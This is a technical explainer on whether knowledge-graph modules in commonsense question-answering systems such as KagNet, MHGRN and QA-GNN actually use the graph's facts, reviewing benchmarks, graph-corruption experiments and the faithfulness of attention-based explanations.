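# Do question-answering models use the knowledge graphs they are given?

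## What is a knowledge-graph module, and what was it said to do?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as labelled links between concepts. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups attached these graphs to question-answering systems. Each system paired a pretrained language model, which processes the question as text, with a second network, the graph module, which processes the part of the graph related to the question. The designers said that the module reasons along chains of facts, and that the chains it weights most heavily show why the system chose its answer.

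Later experiments put that account in doubt. Raman, Chan and colleagues (*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, 2020) found that they could alter the graph extensively with little or no loss of accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*GNN Is a Counter?*, 2021) replaced the module with a tiny network that in effect counts edges, and this network scored higher than the modules it replaced. How much these results matter depends on what the modules compute and how large their original gains were.

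### The graph and the two benchmarks

Most of this work uses ConceptNet, a free graph of everyday knowledge. It stores each fact as an edge, written as a triple of a head, a relation and a tail. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) gives the example (dog, HasA, tail), which records that a dog has a tail. ConceptNet has 36 core relation types, some specific (AtLocation, UsedFor, Causes) and some vague (RelatedTo). The facts come from crowd-sourcing, online games and existing dictionaries and databases, and Wiktionary alone supplies 18.1 million of the roughly 21 million edges. A node is a word or phrase, usually with no distinction between its senses, so every meaning of "lead" shares one node.

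Question-answering systems work with a cut-down version. The one used in *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) has 799,273 nodes and 2,487,810 edges. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also merged the relation types into 17 to make the graph denser. *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used the same 17 types and added a reverse for each, making 34. The merging removes some meaning before any training, because Synonym, SimilarTo and RelatedTo all get the same label.

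Two multiple-choice tests are the standard benchmarks. The first is *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), for which crowd workers wrote questions around concepts that ConceptNet links. One question asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water, and the choices are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. Each question has five choices, and the version that these systems use has 12,102 questions. Guessing gives 20%, people score 88.9%, and the best model in the original paper, a fine-tuned BERT-large, scored 55.9%.

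OpenBookQA is smaller, with 5,957 questions and four choices each. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, modelled it on open-book exams. Each question starts from one of 1,326 elementary science facts, and answering it usually takes some common knowledge as well. For example, working out that a steel spoon lets more heat through than a pair of jeans takes the science fact that metal conducts heat and the everyday fact that steel is metal. People score close to 92%. In the systems discussed here, ConceptNet is supposed to supply the common knowledge.

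### From a question to a score

Feng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a CommonsenseQA question about where a child sits at a desk. The right answer is "schoolroom", and the wrong ones include "office building" and "library".

The system processes each answer choice separately. For "schoolroom", it first looks for ConceptNet concepts in the text and finds *child*, *sit* and *desk* in the question and *schoolroom* in the choice. Lin and colleagues point out that simple matching can pick up unhelpful concepts. If a question asks what sort of pain comes from sitting too close to the television, it picks up *sort*, which is irrelevant, and *close*, which is ambiguous. They added some rules to clean up the matches and left the remaining noise to later stages.

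Next the system retrieves a subgraph, the part of ConceptNet that lies on short paths between the matched concepts. Lin and colleagues searched for paths of up to three edges from question concepts to answer concepts. Feng and colleagues collected every concept on a two-edge path between matched concepts and kept all the edges among the collected concepts. In the example, one path runs from *child* to *classroom* by an AtLocation edge, then to *schoolroom* by a Synonym edge. The system repeats this for "library", "office building" and the other choices, so a five-choice question has five different subgraphs. These can be large and contain a lot of irrelevant material. Yasunaga and colleagues counted more than 400 nodes on average when they allowed three-hop neighbours.

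A text encoder, which is a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, turns the question and the choice into a vector (a list of numbers). The graph module turns the subgraph into another vector. A small classifier network then maps the two vectors to a single number:

score(x, y) = classifier(text vector, graph vector)

Here x is the question and y is an answer choice, and the system picks the choice with the highest score. Raman and colleagues give this as the general form and note that the systems differ mainly in the design of their graph modules.

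Training adjusts the classifier and the graph module, and usually the text encoder too, so as to raise the score of the correct choice y* relative to the others. In most of these systems it minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{score}(x,y^*))}{\sum_{y}\exp(\text{score}(x,y))}$$

The correct answer is the only supervision, with no labels for which path through the graph is relevant. The loss is the same whether the score came from a sensible path, a senseless one, or the text vector alone.

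### Four designs for the graph module

The Relation Network is the simplest of the four and did not start out as a tool for knowledge graphs. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, proposed it as a "plug-and-play module" and tested it on questions about images, among other tasks. As *Working Memory Networks* (2018) describes the method, it groups the inputs in pairs, passes each pair through a neural network, adds up the outputs and passes the total through another network. In the adaptation to ConceptNet that Feng and colleagues describe, the pairs are question concepts and answer concepts with an edge between them. For each edge from a question concept j to an answer concept i with relation type r, the module computes

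$$\text{MLP}(h_j \oplus e_r \oplus h_i)$$

where h_j and h_i are the vectors of the two concepts, e_r is the vector of the relation type, ⊕ joins vectors end to end, and MLP is a small feed-forward network. It then pools the results, for example by averaging. The path from *child* through *classroom* to *schoolroom* has two edges, so this one-hop version cannot use it. A two-hop version can.

KagNet is designed for longer paths. It starts with vectors for concepts and relation types that Lin and colleagues pretrained on the graph. A graph neural network first mixes each concept's vector with those of its neighbours, ignoring relation types and the direction of edges. An LSTM (a network that processes a sequence one step at a time) then encodes every path from a question concept to an answer concept, triple by triple, including the relation types. The module combines the paths by attention,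 meaning learned weights that sum to one and set how much each item contributes. One set of weights applies to the paths between each pair of concepts, and another applies to the pairs. KagNet differs slightly from the general formula because the text vector is used inside the graph module, and the final classifier receives only the combined result. Its main practical drawback is the computation it needs, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

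Feng and colleagues designed MHGRN, the multi-hop graph relation network, to avoid that cost. It is a graph neural network in which a node receives messages from concepts several edges away in a single step. Leaving out some padding matrices, the message that concept i receives over paths of k edges is

$$z_i^k = \sum_{(j,r_1,\dots,r_k,i)} \frac{\alpha(j,r_1,\dots,r_k,i)}{d_i^k}\; W_{r_k}^k \cdots W_{r_1}^1 x_j$$

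where x_j is the vector of the concept at the start of the path, each W is a learned matrix for one relation type at one position, α is the attention weight of the path and d normalises the weights. In the example, the module takes the vector for *child*, multiplies it by the matrix for AtLocation and then by the matrix for RelatedTo (which has absorbed Synonym), and delivers the result to *schoolroom*. The vector for *classroom*, the concept in the middle, plays no part in that message.

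The attention weight α is a product of learned terms for the relation types on the path, for each pair of adjacent relation types, and for the node types at the two ends. A node type records only whether a concept comes from the question, the answer choices or neither. The terms for adjacent pairs are meant to lower the weight of illogical sequences, such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf. The other terms also depend on the text vector. For a given question and choice, two paths with the same sequence of relation types and the same node types at their ends get the same α, even if their concepts differ.

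QA-GNN, by Yasunaga and colleagues, ties the text and the graph together more closely by adding a node that stands for the question and answer choice. This node starts with the text encoder's vector and connects to every matched concept, so text and graph can influence each other over five rounds of updates. QA-GNN also scores each concept's relevance by appending its name to the question and choice and using a language model to compute the name's probability in that context. It keeps the 200 highest-scoring nodes. A message between two nodes depends on the sender's vector, the node types and the relation type, and the attention weights also depend on the relevance scores. The final classifier combines the text encoder's vector, the updated vector of the added node and a pooled vector for the graph.

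Cutting the links between the added node and the graph lowered accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set from 76.5% to 74.8%. Leaving relation types out of the messages and the attention lowered it less, to 75.6%.

The table shows what each module takes as input besides the connections themselves. For the last three it follows Wang and colleagues.

| Module | Node vectors | Relation types | Node types | Relevance scores |
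|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | yes | yes | only to select edges | no |
| KagNet | yes | yes | no | no |
| MHGRN | yes | yes | yes | no |
| QA-GNN | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### How large the gains were

Researchers measure what a graph module adds by comparing the full model with a no-graph baseline, which is the same text encoder trained and tested without the module. The official CommonsenseQA test answers are not public, so most comparisons use an "in-house" split, for which Lin and colleagues set aside 1,241 training questions for testing. The scores below, from Feng and colleagues and Yasunaga and colleagues, are the percentages of questions answered correctly with RoBERTa-large as the text encoder. The figures in brackets give the spread over repeated training runs.

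| System | CommonsenseQA (in-house test) | OpenBookQA (test) |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 68.7 (±0.6) | 64.8 (±2.4) |
| Relation Network, one hop | 69.1 (±0.2) | 63.7 (±2.3) |
| Relation Network, two hops | 69.6 (±3.8) | 65.2 (±1.2) |
| KagNet | 69.0 (±0.8) | – |
| MHGRN | 71.1 (±0.8) | 66.9 (±1.2) |
| QA-GNN | 73.4 (±0.9) | 67.8 (±2.8) |

KagNet's gain of 0.3 points comes to about four questions out of 1,241 and is smaller than the variation between runs. Its designers had earlier reported a larger gain with BERT, where KagNet raised official test accuracy from 56.7% to 58.9%. With RoBERTa, they too had found only a small gain, with development accuracy rising from 77.47% to 77.56%, or roughly one extra question.

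MHGRN's gain of 2.4 points (about 30 questions) and QA-GNN's gain of 4.7 points (just under 60) are harder to attribute to chance. The evidence is less clear on OpenBookQA, whose test set has only 500 questions, because QA-GNN's gain of 3 points is about as large as the spread. The evidence looks stronger with AristoRoBERTa, a version of the encoder that also receives relevant science facts as text. With that encoder, QA-GNN raised accuracy from 78.4% to 82.8%.

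Adding a graph does not always help. RGCN, a standard graph neural network that uses a separate matrix for each relation type, scored slightly below the no-graph baseline on CommonsenseQA and more than two points below it on OpenBookQA. A better text encoder can also shrink the benefit. MHGRN added 5.2 points on the CommonsenseQA in-house test with BERT-large, but 2.4 with RoBERTa-large. One plausible explanation is that the stronger encoder had already learned some of the graph's information from ordinary text.

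These systems date from 2019 to 2022, and language models with no graph module have since overtaken them. Even at the time, UnifiedQA, a text model with 11 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on the official CommonsenseQA test, against 76.1% for QA-GNN, which had about 360 million. *ABCD* (2026) reports roughly 75% to 80% for Qwen3-14B, depending on the test conditions. *Multiple Choice Question Answering on CommonsenseQA (CQA)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, listed 85.1% for Qwen3 30B in February 2026. The conditions differ too much for a close comparison with the table above, but both Qwen models are open and of modest size, so their scores probably understate what the strongest current systems can do.

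Researchers have also changed how they use the graph. GreaseLM (2022) exchanged information between the text and the graph while it processed a question. The model in *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) instead trains on multiple-choice questions made from graph facts, and at prediction time it needs only the text of the question and the candidate answers.

### What the designers claimed

Graph modules were said to make predictions easier to explain as well as more accurate. A language model's knowledge is spread through its parameters, which Feng and colleagues argued makes it hard to recover the evidence behind a prediction. The facts in a knowledge graph are explicit, so if a module computes its answer from them, a person should be able to look up which ones it used.

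Lin and colleagues explained a prediction by picking out the pairs of concepts with the highest attention weights, then the top-ranked paths between them. They wrote that these weights make the model "transparent and interpretable" and so lead to "trustworthy inferences". Feng and colleagues extracted a single path from MHGRN by choosing the answer concept with the highest weight, then the path length with the highest weight, and finally the path with the highest α. They presented this path as "evidence for model predictions". Wang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a language model to generate new paths between concepts, to make up for the graph's limited coverage, and said these could provide "structured evidence" for answering commonsense questions.

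Yasunaga and colleagues traced high attention weights through the graph instead of listing separate paths. For a question about a crab whose answer is "salt water", the trace passes through *sea* and *ocean*, concepts that need not appear in the question. They also claimed that QA-GNN was better at what they called structured reasoning, such as handling negation. On questions with words like "not" or "unlikely", it scored 58.8%, against 54.2% for RoBERTa alone.

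A pilot study gave some independent support to the idea that a graph neural network can reason over facts. QA-GNN was trained to answer logical queries on a knowledge graph, such as "who are the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup?" The right answer was among its top three 40% of the time, compared with 15% for a language model alone. The architecture can therefore learn to follow facts when the task requires it, but the text encoder can often answer commonsense questions without the graph.

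Raman and colleagues summed up the common assumption that these models perform better because, like people, they base their predictions on meaningful paths in the graph. The claim that attention reveals the reasons for an answer is separate and could be false even if this assumption were true, because a model might depend on some facts in the graph while giving its largest attention weights to others.

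## What would show that a model uses the facts in the graph?

A higher score than the no-graph baseline shows that adding the module helped, but not what in the graph, if anything, the model relied on. Researchers test this by changing the graph and measuring the effect on the answers. Such a test can only distinguish between explanations that predict different results.

### Four hypotheses

Take again the question about where a child sits at a desk. Suppose that the subgraph for "schoolroom" has these six edges, invented for illustration:

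- (child, AtLocation, classroom)
- (classroom, RelatedTo, schoolroom)
- (desk, AtLocation, schoolroom)
- (desk, AtLocation, classroom)
- (child, CapableOf, sit)
- (sit, RelatedTo, classroom)

Suppose also that the subgraph for "library" has only two facts, (desk, AtLocation, library) and (child, CapableOf, sit). A model might prefer "schoolroom" for any of four reasons.

- Facts: it relies on particular facts, such as that classrooms contain children and that a classroom is much the same thing as a schoolroom.
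- Typed structure: it relies on how many edges of each relation type there are. "Schoolroom" has three AtLocation edges and "library" has one.
- Connectivity: it relies on the number and pattern of links, whatever their labels. "Schoolroom" has six links, and "library" has two.
- Text only: it relies on nothing in the graph at test time, because the text encoder already associates children and desks with schoolrooms. The module might still have helped during training.

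All four lead to the same answer here, so accuracy on the original graph cannot distinguish between them. More than one can also be true of the same model, for instance if it relies on facts for a few questions and on the text for the rest.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table applies when researchers train a model on the original graph and then make the same kind of change to the subgraph of every answer choice, with no side effects. These changes often do have side effects. "Falls" means that accuracy falls towards the no-graph baseline.

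| Intervention | Removes | Leaves intact | Facts | Typed structure | Connectivity | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle relation types within each subgraph, giving e.g. (child, RelatedTo, classroom) | Which relation links which concepts | Number of edges of each type, all links, all concepts | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Shuffle relation types across the whole graph, giving e.g. (child, Causes, classroom) | As above, plus each subgraph's count of each type | All links, all concepts | Falls | Falls | Same | Same |
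| Rewire edges within each subgraph, giving e.g. (desk, AtLocation, sit) | Which concepts have links to each other | Number of edges of each type, all concepts | Falls | Same | Falls if the pattern matters, same if only the number does | Same |
| Delete edges | Relation types and links | Concepts and their vectors | Falls | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Replace node vectors with random ones | Which concept each node stands for | Relation types, links | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
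| Replace the whole graph vector with zeros or noise | Everything from the graph | The text vector | Falls | Falls | Falls | Same |

Deleting edges is a good test of the text-only hypothesis, but a drop in accuracy would be consistent with any of the other three hypotheses. Changing the relation types is more informative if the scope of the shuffling is clear. Raman and colleagues swapped relation types between edges drawn from all of ConceptNet, so "schoolroom" could end up with no AtLocation edges. They also rewired edges to concepts from anywhere in the graph. If a system then retrieves its subgraphs from the rewired graph, most of the altered edges will lead to concepts outside those subgraphs, so the effect is close to deleting those edges.

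Changes to a graph differ in how much meaning they remove, so this is also worth checking. Raman and colleagues used a separate model to score the plausibility of the edges from 0 to 1. The average was 0.940 for the original graph and still 0.831 after they swapped the relation types. It fell to 0.329 when they gave each edge the relation type with the lowest score. Deleting edges left it at 0.933, because the average covers only the edges that remain.

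Deletion also reduces both the number of true facts and the number of edges, so it can't separate their effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated them in *KG4RecEval*, a study of recommender systems. In one experiment they replaced the head, relation and tail of a growing share of facts at random, which kept the number of facts constant. In another they deleted facts.

*Towards a Taxonomy of Graph Learning Datasets* (2021) describes a variant that replaces each node's vector with a code for the number of edges the node has. If a model does just as well with those codes, it needs information about how many edges each node has but not about what the node stands for.

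These drops in accuracy should all be small, because the modules added only a few points. A model that could rely on its text encoder instead would lose about as much as its module had added, which for KagNet is too little to distinguish from chance. A model can lose more than its module added if training made it depend on the graph for questions that a text-only model learns to answer from the text.

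### Corrupting the graph before or after training

Raman and colleagues trained each model on the original graph, froze it, and corrupted the graph only for testing. This shows whether the trained model needs the information they removed. In *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2022) instead trained new models, ten for each condition. They shuffled the subgraphs across questions, so the question about a desk might be paired with facts about whales. This shows whether the same design can do as well when trained without the relevant facts.

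The two tests can give different results for the same system. Suppose a model uses facts from the graph to answer 30 questions, but could have learned to answer them from the text. Corrupting the graph at test time would make the model get those questions wrong, but retraining it on a corrupted graph would not, because it would learn to answer them from the text instead.

Aglionby and Teufel found that shuffling hardly changed accuracy, and they concluded that the graph module has minimal influence on the answer. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports, because a model trained on irrelevant subgraphs learns to ignore them, and a model trained on the right subgraphs might not ignore those. The result does show that the design can reach about the same accuracy without relevant facts. The same limit applies to the experiments in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*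 (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which gave language models random facts in both training and testing.

In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) use retraining to judge datasets rather than models. They remove or randomise the edges of a dataset's graphs, connect every pair of nodes, or make similar changes to the node features, and tune a separate model on each version. If the scores do not differ significantly from those on the original data, they take this as evidence that the altered part holds no "(non-redundant) task-relevant information". "Non-redundant" matters for ConceptNet, which could contain exactly the right facts and still add nothing because the text encoder has already learned them. Coupette and colleagues also note that the measure depends partly on the models, so a better graph module might extract information that the tested ones missed.

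### Unfamiliar input

A frozen model may fail on a corrupted graph just because the graph looks unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be in image classification. Their model correctly identified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour. New models trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the frozen model failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

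Replacing the graph vector with zeros or noise can similarly lower accuracy even if the original vector carried nothing useful. The classifiers in these systems are usually small neural networks, so an unfamiliar graph vector g can change how they respond to the text vector t. In a linear classifier with score w·t + u·g, giving every answer choice the same g would add the same amount to each score, so only the text would affect their ranking. Noise is worse than zeros because a different random vector for each choice shifts each score by a different arbitrary amount.

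In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that when a single trained model's confidence drops after someone replaces part of the input, the replacement is clearly the cause. They add that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object to testing with unfamiliar inputs because the model's response depends heavily on the random starting weights and the training settings, which people do not expect a measure of importance to reflect. Their remedy, adding a second copy of each training example with most of the input removed, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. A graph module could likewise be trained on extra copies of each question without the subgraph, so that an empty graph would be a familiar input.

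Another safeguard is to compare a corrupted graph with no graph as well as with the original. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, did this with a language model that receives a graph as a sequence of vectors and must give the number of links, from one to five, on the shortest route between two nodes. On DBLP, a citation-style graph, the model scored 34.0% with the graph in readable order, 15.0% with no graph and 6.0% with the vectors shuffled. Comparing only the readable and shuffled versions would suggest that the graph added 28 points, but removing it lowered the score by only 19. The other 9 points were lost because the shuffled input made the model do worse than it did with no graph. Guessing would score 20%, so some of the loss probably came from badly formed answers. On a biomedical graph, the model scored 57.8% with the graph and 57.1% without it, so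 it hardly needed the graph there.

If a frozen model stays accurate when its graph is heavily corrupted, that is fairly strong evidence that it did not need what was removed to reach that accuracy. A drop in accuracy is less informative, because unfamiliar input usually does harm and may be the cause, especially if accuracy falls below the no-graph baseline. Raman and colleagues saw a drop of this kind when they deleted ConceptNet's edges and tested on CommonsenseQA.

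### Unchanged accuracy and changed answers

Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. If a corrupted graph makes a model miss 100 questions it used to answer correctly and correctly answer 100 it used to miss, its accuracy on the 1,241-question CommonsenseQA test stays the same, even though at least 16% of its answers are different. Such a model clearly responds to the graph, so the text-only hypothesis would be false for it.

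Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in recent large language models. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions and sampled each model's answers repeatedly. If Δᵢ is the change in the probability of a correct answer to question i, the change in accuracy is the average of Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel. They also averaged the absolute values:

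$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

For Grok 4.20 without reasoning, accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark changed by only 0.1 points, but instability was 5.4 points. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 21.4 points. The last two figures exclude an estimate of the variation that repeated sampling alone would produce.

Tests on graph modules need a similar correction if they involve retraining, since two models trained on the same graph will also give different answers to some questions. A frozen classifier with its random elements switched off always gives the same answer to the same input, so any change in its answers comes from the change in the graph.

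Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning*, measure agreement directly, but they remove the text rather than the graph. They detach the text encoder from a trained model without retraining it, then count the share of questions on which the answer stays the same. High agreement would suggest that the graph module can produce the model's answers on its own. Low agreement is harder to interpret, because the detached model receives unfamiliar input. Agreement also needs a baseline, because two models that are each right on 70% of questions must agree on at least 40% of them.

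The same caution applies when a simple model replaces a complex one and matches its score. On a graph from PubMed, Guo and colleagues' system answered 52.0% of questions correctly and a plain graph neural network 47.5%. Yet only the first system was right on 25.2% of the questions, and only the second on 20.8%.

Researchers also have to use the same questions in every condition. In tests of language models that received graph facts as text, *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a score of 0.591 with only the relevant facts and 0.737 with 25 facts. The difference came from which questions were in each condition, not from the added irrelevant facts.

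### Using the graph as a person would

Raman and colleagues asked whether models use the graph in a "human-like manner". They reasoned that if a corrupted graph makes little sense to people, a human-like model should do worse with it. Of the four hypotheses, only the one about facts meets this standard. A model that counts AtLocation edges fails it, even though the count is information from the graph and may help the model choose the right answer.

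Raman and colleagues found that models scored higher on OpenBookQA with corrupted graphs than with random numbers in place of the graph vector. They took this to mean that the corrupted graphs still held useful information, although the random numbers may also have lowered scores because they were unfamiliar input. A model can therefore get useful information from a graph without using its facts as a person would.

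The standard also assumes that people would need the graph. Someone who already knows where children sit at desks would ignore a nonsensical graph and answer correctly, so stable accuracy on easy questions does not show that a model reasons unlike a person. A more direct test would make the answer depend on the graph, then change the facts without changing the edge counts. Suppose a question asks which room to visit for a blicket, an invented object. One version of the graph places the blicket in the kitchen and a hammer in the garage, and the other swaps them. Each room has one AtLocation edge in both versions, so counting edges could not determine the answer, but a person reading the facts would switch from the kitchen to the garage.

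## What happens to accuracy when the graph is corrupted?

The effect depends on the benchmark. Raman and colleagues found that on CommonsenseQA, every simple way of corrupting ConceptNet eliminated the accuracy that the graph module had added. On OpenBookQA, the models kept most of the added accuracy even with almost every edge deleted. This difference is easy to miss because in their abstract they report only that a learned method "(or even simple heuristics)" can corrupt a graph while preserving performance, and the question-answering results on their conference slides cover only OpenBookQA.

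### Four simple corruptions

Raman and colleagues tested MHGRN and a version of the Relation Network that combines paths by attention. Their text encoder was BERT-Base, which is much smaller than RoBERTa-large, so their CommonsenseQA scores are well below those in the earlier table. They changed every edge in the graph after training and averaged the scores over three runs.

Four of their methods follow simple rules. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

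| Method | What it does to an edge | (child, AtLocation, classroom) might become |
|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping | Swaps its relation type with that of another random edge | (child, RelatedTo, classroom) |
| Relation replacement | Gives it the relation type that a separate scoring model rates least plausible | (child, MadeOf, classroom) |
| Edge rewiring | Replaces its tail with a random concept that has no link to the head | (child, AtLocation, whale) |
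| Edge deletion | Removes it, until only 10 edges remain in the whole graph | – |

Relation swapping is the mildest of these changes. It preserves the number of edges of each type across ConceptNet, though not within individual subgraphs. Swapping two edges of the same type changes nothing, and a vague type such as RelatedTo suits almost any pair of concepts. Relation replacement is harsher because it is designed to give each edge the worst label.

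Both of these methods change neither the links nor the concepts' vectors. In MHGRN, the vector for *child* still reaches *schoolroom* through *classroom*, but the module multiplies it by the matrices for different relation types and gives the path a different attention weight.

Rewiring edges leaves almost as few links between the concepts in a question and answer choice as deleting the edges does. If the graph has about 800,000 concepts, and the question and answer choice mention ten of them, a rewired edge from one of the ten has less than a 1 in 80,000 chance of landing on another of the ten.

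### A corruption learned from the answers

The fifth method, which Raman and colleagues call RL-RR, also replaces relation types, but it chooses the replacements with a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from a reward. The method is meant to make the graph as different as possible from the original while keeping the frozen model accurate.

At each step, the agent takes a random concept, chooses one of the edges attached to it, and chooses a new relation type for that edge. It can only choose from the K types that would make the graph least plausible. It takes as many steps as the graph has edges. To make its choices, it uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each option will eventually bring. The network has one part for choosing the edge and another for choosing the relation type:

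$$Q_1(\text{edge} \mid \text{state}, \text{concept}) \qquad Q_2(\text{relation type} \mid \text{state}, \text{concept}, \text{edge})$$

The state is a running summary of the changes so far, which an LSTM updates after each choice. Raman and colleagues avoided using a graph neural network for this, though it might seem more natural, because they were testing whether such networks capture a graph's information. They calculated the reward only once every several steps because running the question-answering model after every change would have taken too long. They shuffled those steps before updating the agent so that their order would not affect what it learned.

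The reward depends on the true answers. It rises as the model's predictions get closer to them, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the true distribution puts all its weight on the correct choice y*, the divergence in its usual direction simplifies to

$$\sum_y p_{\text{true}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{true}}(y)}{p_{\text{model}}(y)} = -\log p_{\text{model}}(y^*)$$

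Ordinary training minimises a loss to fit the model to the graph, and RL-RR then uses the same loss to fit the graph's labels to the frozen model.

It therefore matters which questions the reward came from, but Raman and colleagues do not name the split for question answering. They probably used the development set, as they say they did in their recommender experiments. They do describe the agent as maximising g, their notation for performance on the test set. Taken literally, this would mean that the agent used the test answers, but they probably used the notation loosely.

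If the agent did use the test answers, its scores are weak evidence of how well it would do on new questions. It made a choice for each of a very large number of edges, so it could have stored many hints about particular answers in the graph. For example, it could have found a relation type that tends to raise the frozen model's score for an answer and put it on edges near the correct choices. If the agent used only development questions, the new labels must have helped on questions it never saw, which is possible because the same concepts come up in many questions.

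### Measuring the damage

Raman and colleagues used three measures of how similar a corrupted graph G′ is to the original graph G. For all three, a lower value means more damage. The aggregated triple score, or ATS, is the average plausibility of the edges in the corrupted graph:

$$f_{\text{ATS}}(G,G') = \frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{(e_1,r,e_2)\in T'} s_G(e_1,r,e_2)$$

Here T′ is the set of edges in G′, and s_G is the scoring model, trained on the original graph to estimate how likely an edge is to belong to that graph.

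ATS ignores deleted edges, so Raman and colleagues added two measures of structure. One of them, SC2D, uses the local clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links among a concept's neighbours that really exist:

$$c_i = \frac{2\,\text{Tri}(e_i)}{\deg(e_i)\,(\deg(e_i)-1)}$$

Tri(eᵢ) is the number of triangles that include the concept, and deg(eᵢ) is its degree, the number of edges it has. In the six-edge example for "schoolroom", *classroom* has four neighbours, which make six pairs. Two of these pairs are linked (*desk* with *schoolroom*, and *child* with *sit*), so the coefficient is 1/3.

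SC2D calculates the coefficients separately for each relation type and averages them over the types. This gives one vector for the original graph, c_o, and one for the corrupted graph, c_p, each with an entry for every concept. The score is

$$f_{\text{SC2D}}(G,G') = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_o-\mathbf{c}_p\rVert_2}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_o-\mathbf{c}_p\rVert_2+1} = \frac{1}{1+\lVert \mathbf{c}_o-\mathbf{c}_p\rVert_2}$$

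SD2 has the same form but uses degrees instead of clustering coefficients:

$$f_{\text{SD2}}(G,G') = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_o-\mathbf{d}_p\rVert_2}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_o-\mathbf{d}_p\rVert_2+1}$$

The similarity scores for MHGRN were as follows.

| Graph | ATS (CommonsenseQA) | ATS (OpenBookQA) | SC2D (CommonsenseQA) | SD2 (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.940 | 0.934 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
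| Relation swapping | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.144 | 0.0062 |
| Relation replacement | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.091 | 0.0017 |
| Edge rewiring | 0.505 | 0.620 | 0.116 | 0.0023 |
| Edge deletion | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.126 | 0.0020 |
| RL-RR | 0.314 | 0.248 | 0.092 | 0.0018 |

Relation swapping leaves every link in place, yet the resulting graph scores very low on SC2D and SD2, which measure its similarity to the original. SC2D is low because it treats each relation type separately. In the "schoolroom" example, *classroom* has a coefficient of 1/3 if we ignore the labels, but 0 within each relation type. Moving labels can therefore change SC2D greatly without changing which concepts have links.

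The SD2 score for relation swapping, 0.0062, is harder to explain, because the printed formula should give a value near 1. *Classroom* has four edges, so its degrees across relation types add up to four however the edges are labeled. Swapping should therefore barely change the average, except where two edges become identical and merge. The calculation may not have followed the printed formula.

The ATS scores are also puzzling. RL-RR scored slightly lower than relation replacement on both benchmarks. That should not be possible if relation replacement gives each edge its least plausible type, as it is supposed to. One possible explanation is that relation replacement, which picks edges at random, missed some.

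Raman and colleagues checked the measures against people's ratings of paths and found correlations of 0.845 for ATS and 0.932 for both SC2D and SD2. These are high, but the ratings covered only two graphs on each of two benchmarks. With so few points, almost any measure that separates the original graph from the corrupted one would correlate well. ATS is still useful as a rough guide to how much sense the remaining edges make. SC2D and SD2 add little because they are low for every corruption.

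### Opposite results on the two benchmarks

The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, Relation Network | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, Relation Network | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-graph baseline | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
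| Relation replacement | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edge rewiring | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edge deletion | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| RL-RR | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

On CommonsenseQA, the original graph added 3.8 points to MHGRN's accuracy and 3.5 points to the Relation Network's. All four simple methods removed the whole gain, and deletion pushed both models below the baseline. Only RL-RR preserved some of the gain, a little over half for each model.

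Accuracy fell gradually as more edges were corrupted. With relation swapping, MHGRN's accuracy fell to the no-graph level only when all the edges had changed. With relation replacement, which gives edges worse labels, it fell to that level when 60% of the edges had changed. With RL-RR, it stayed above that level throughout.

These results suggest that on CommonsenseQA the models use information from the graph, including relation types. If they relied only on the text, or only on the pattern of links, swapping relations should not have changed accuracy. Unfamiliar input could explain some of the drop, but a swapped graph keeps the same relation types in the same overall proportions as the original, so it is much less unfamiliar than an empty one.

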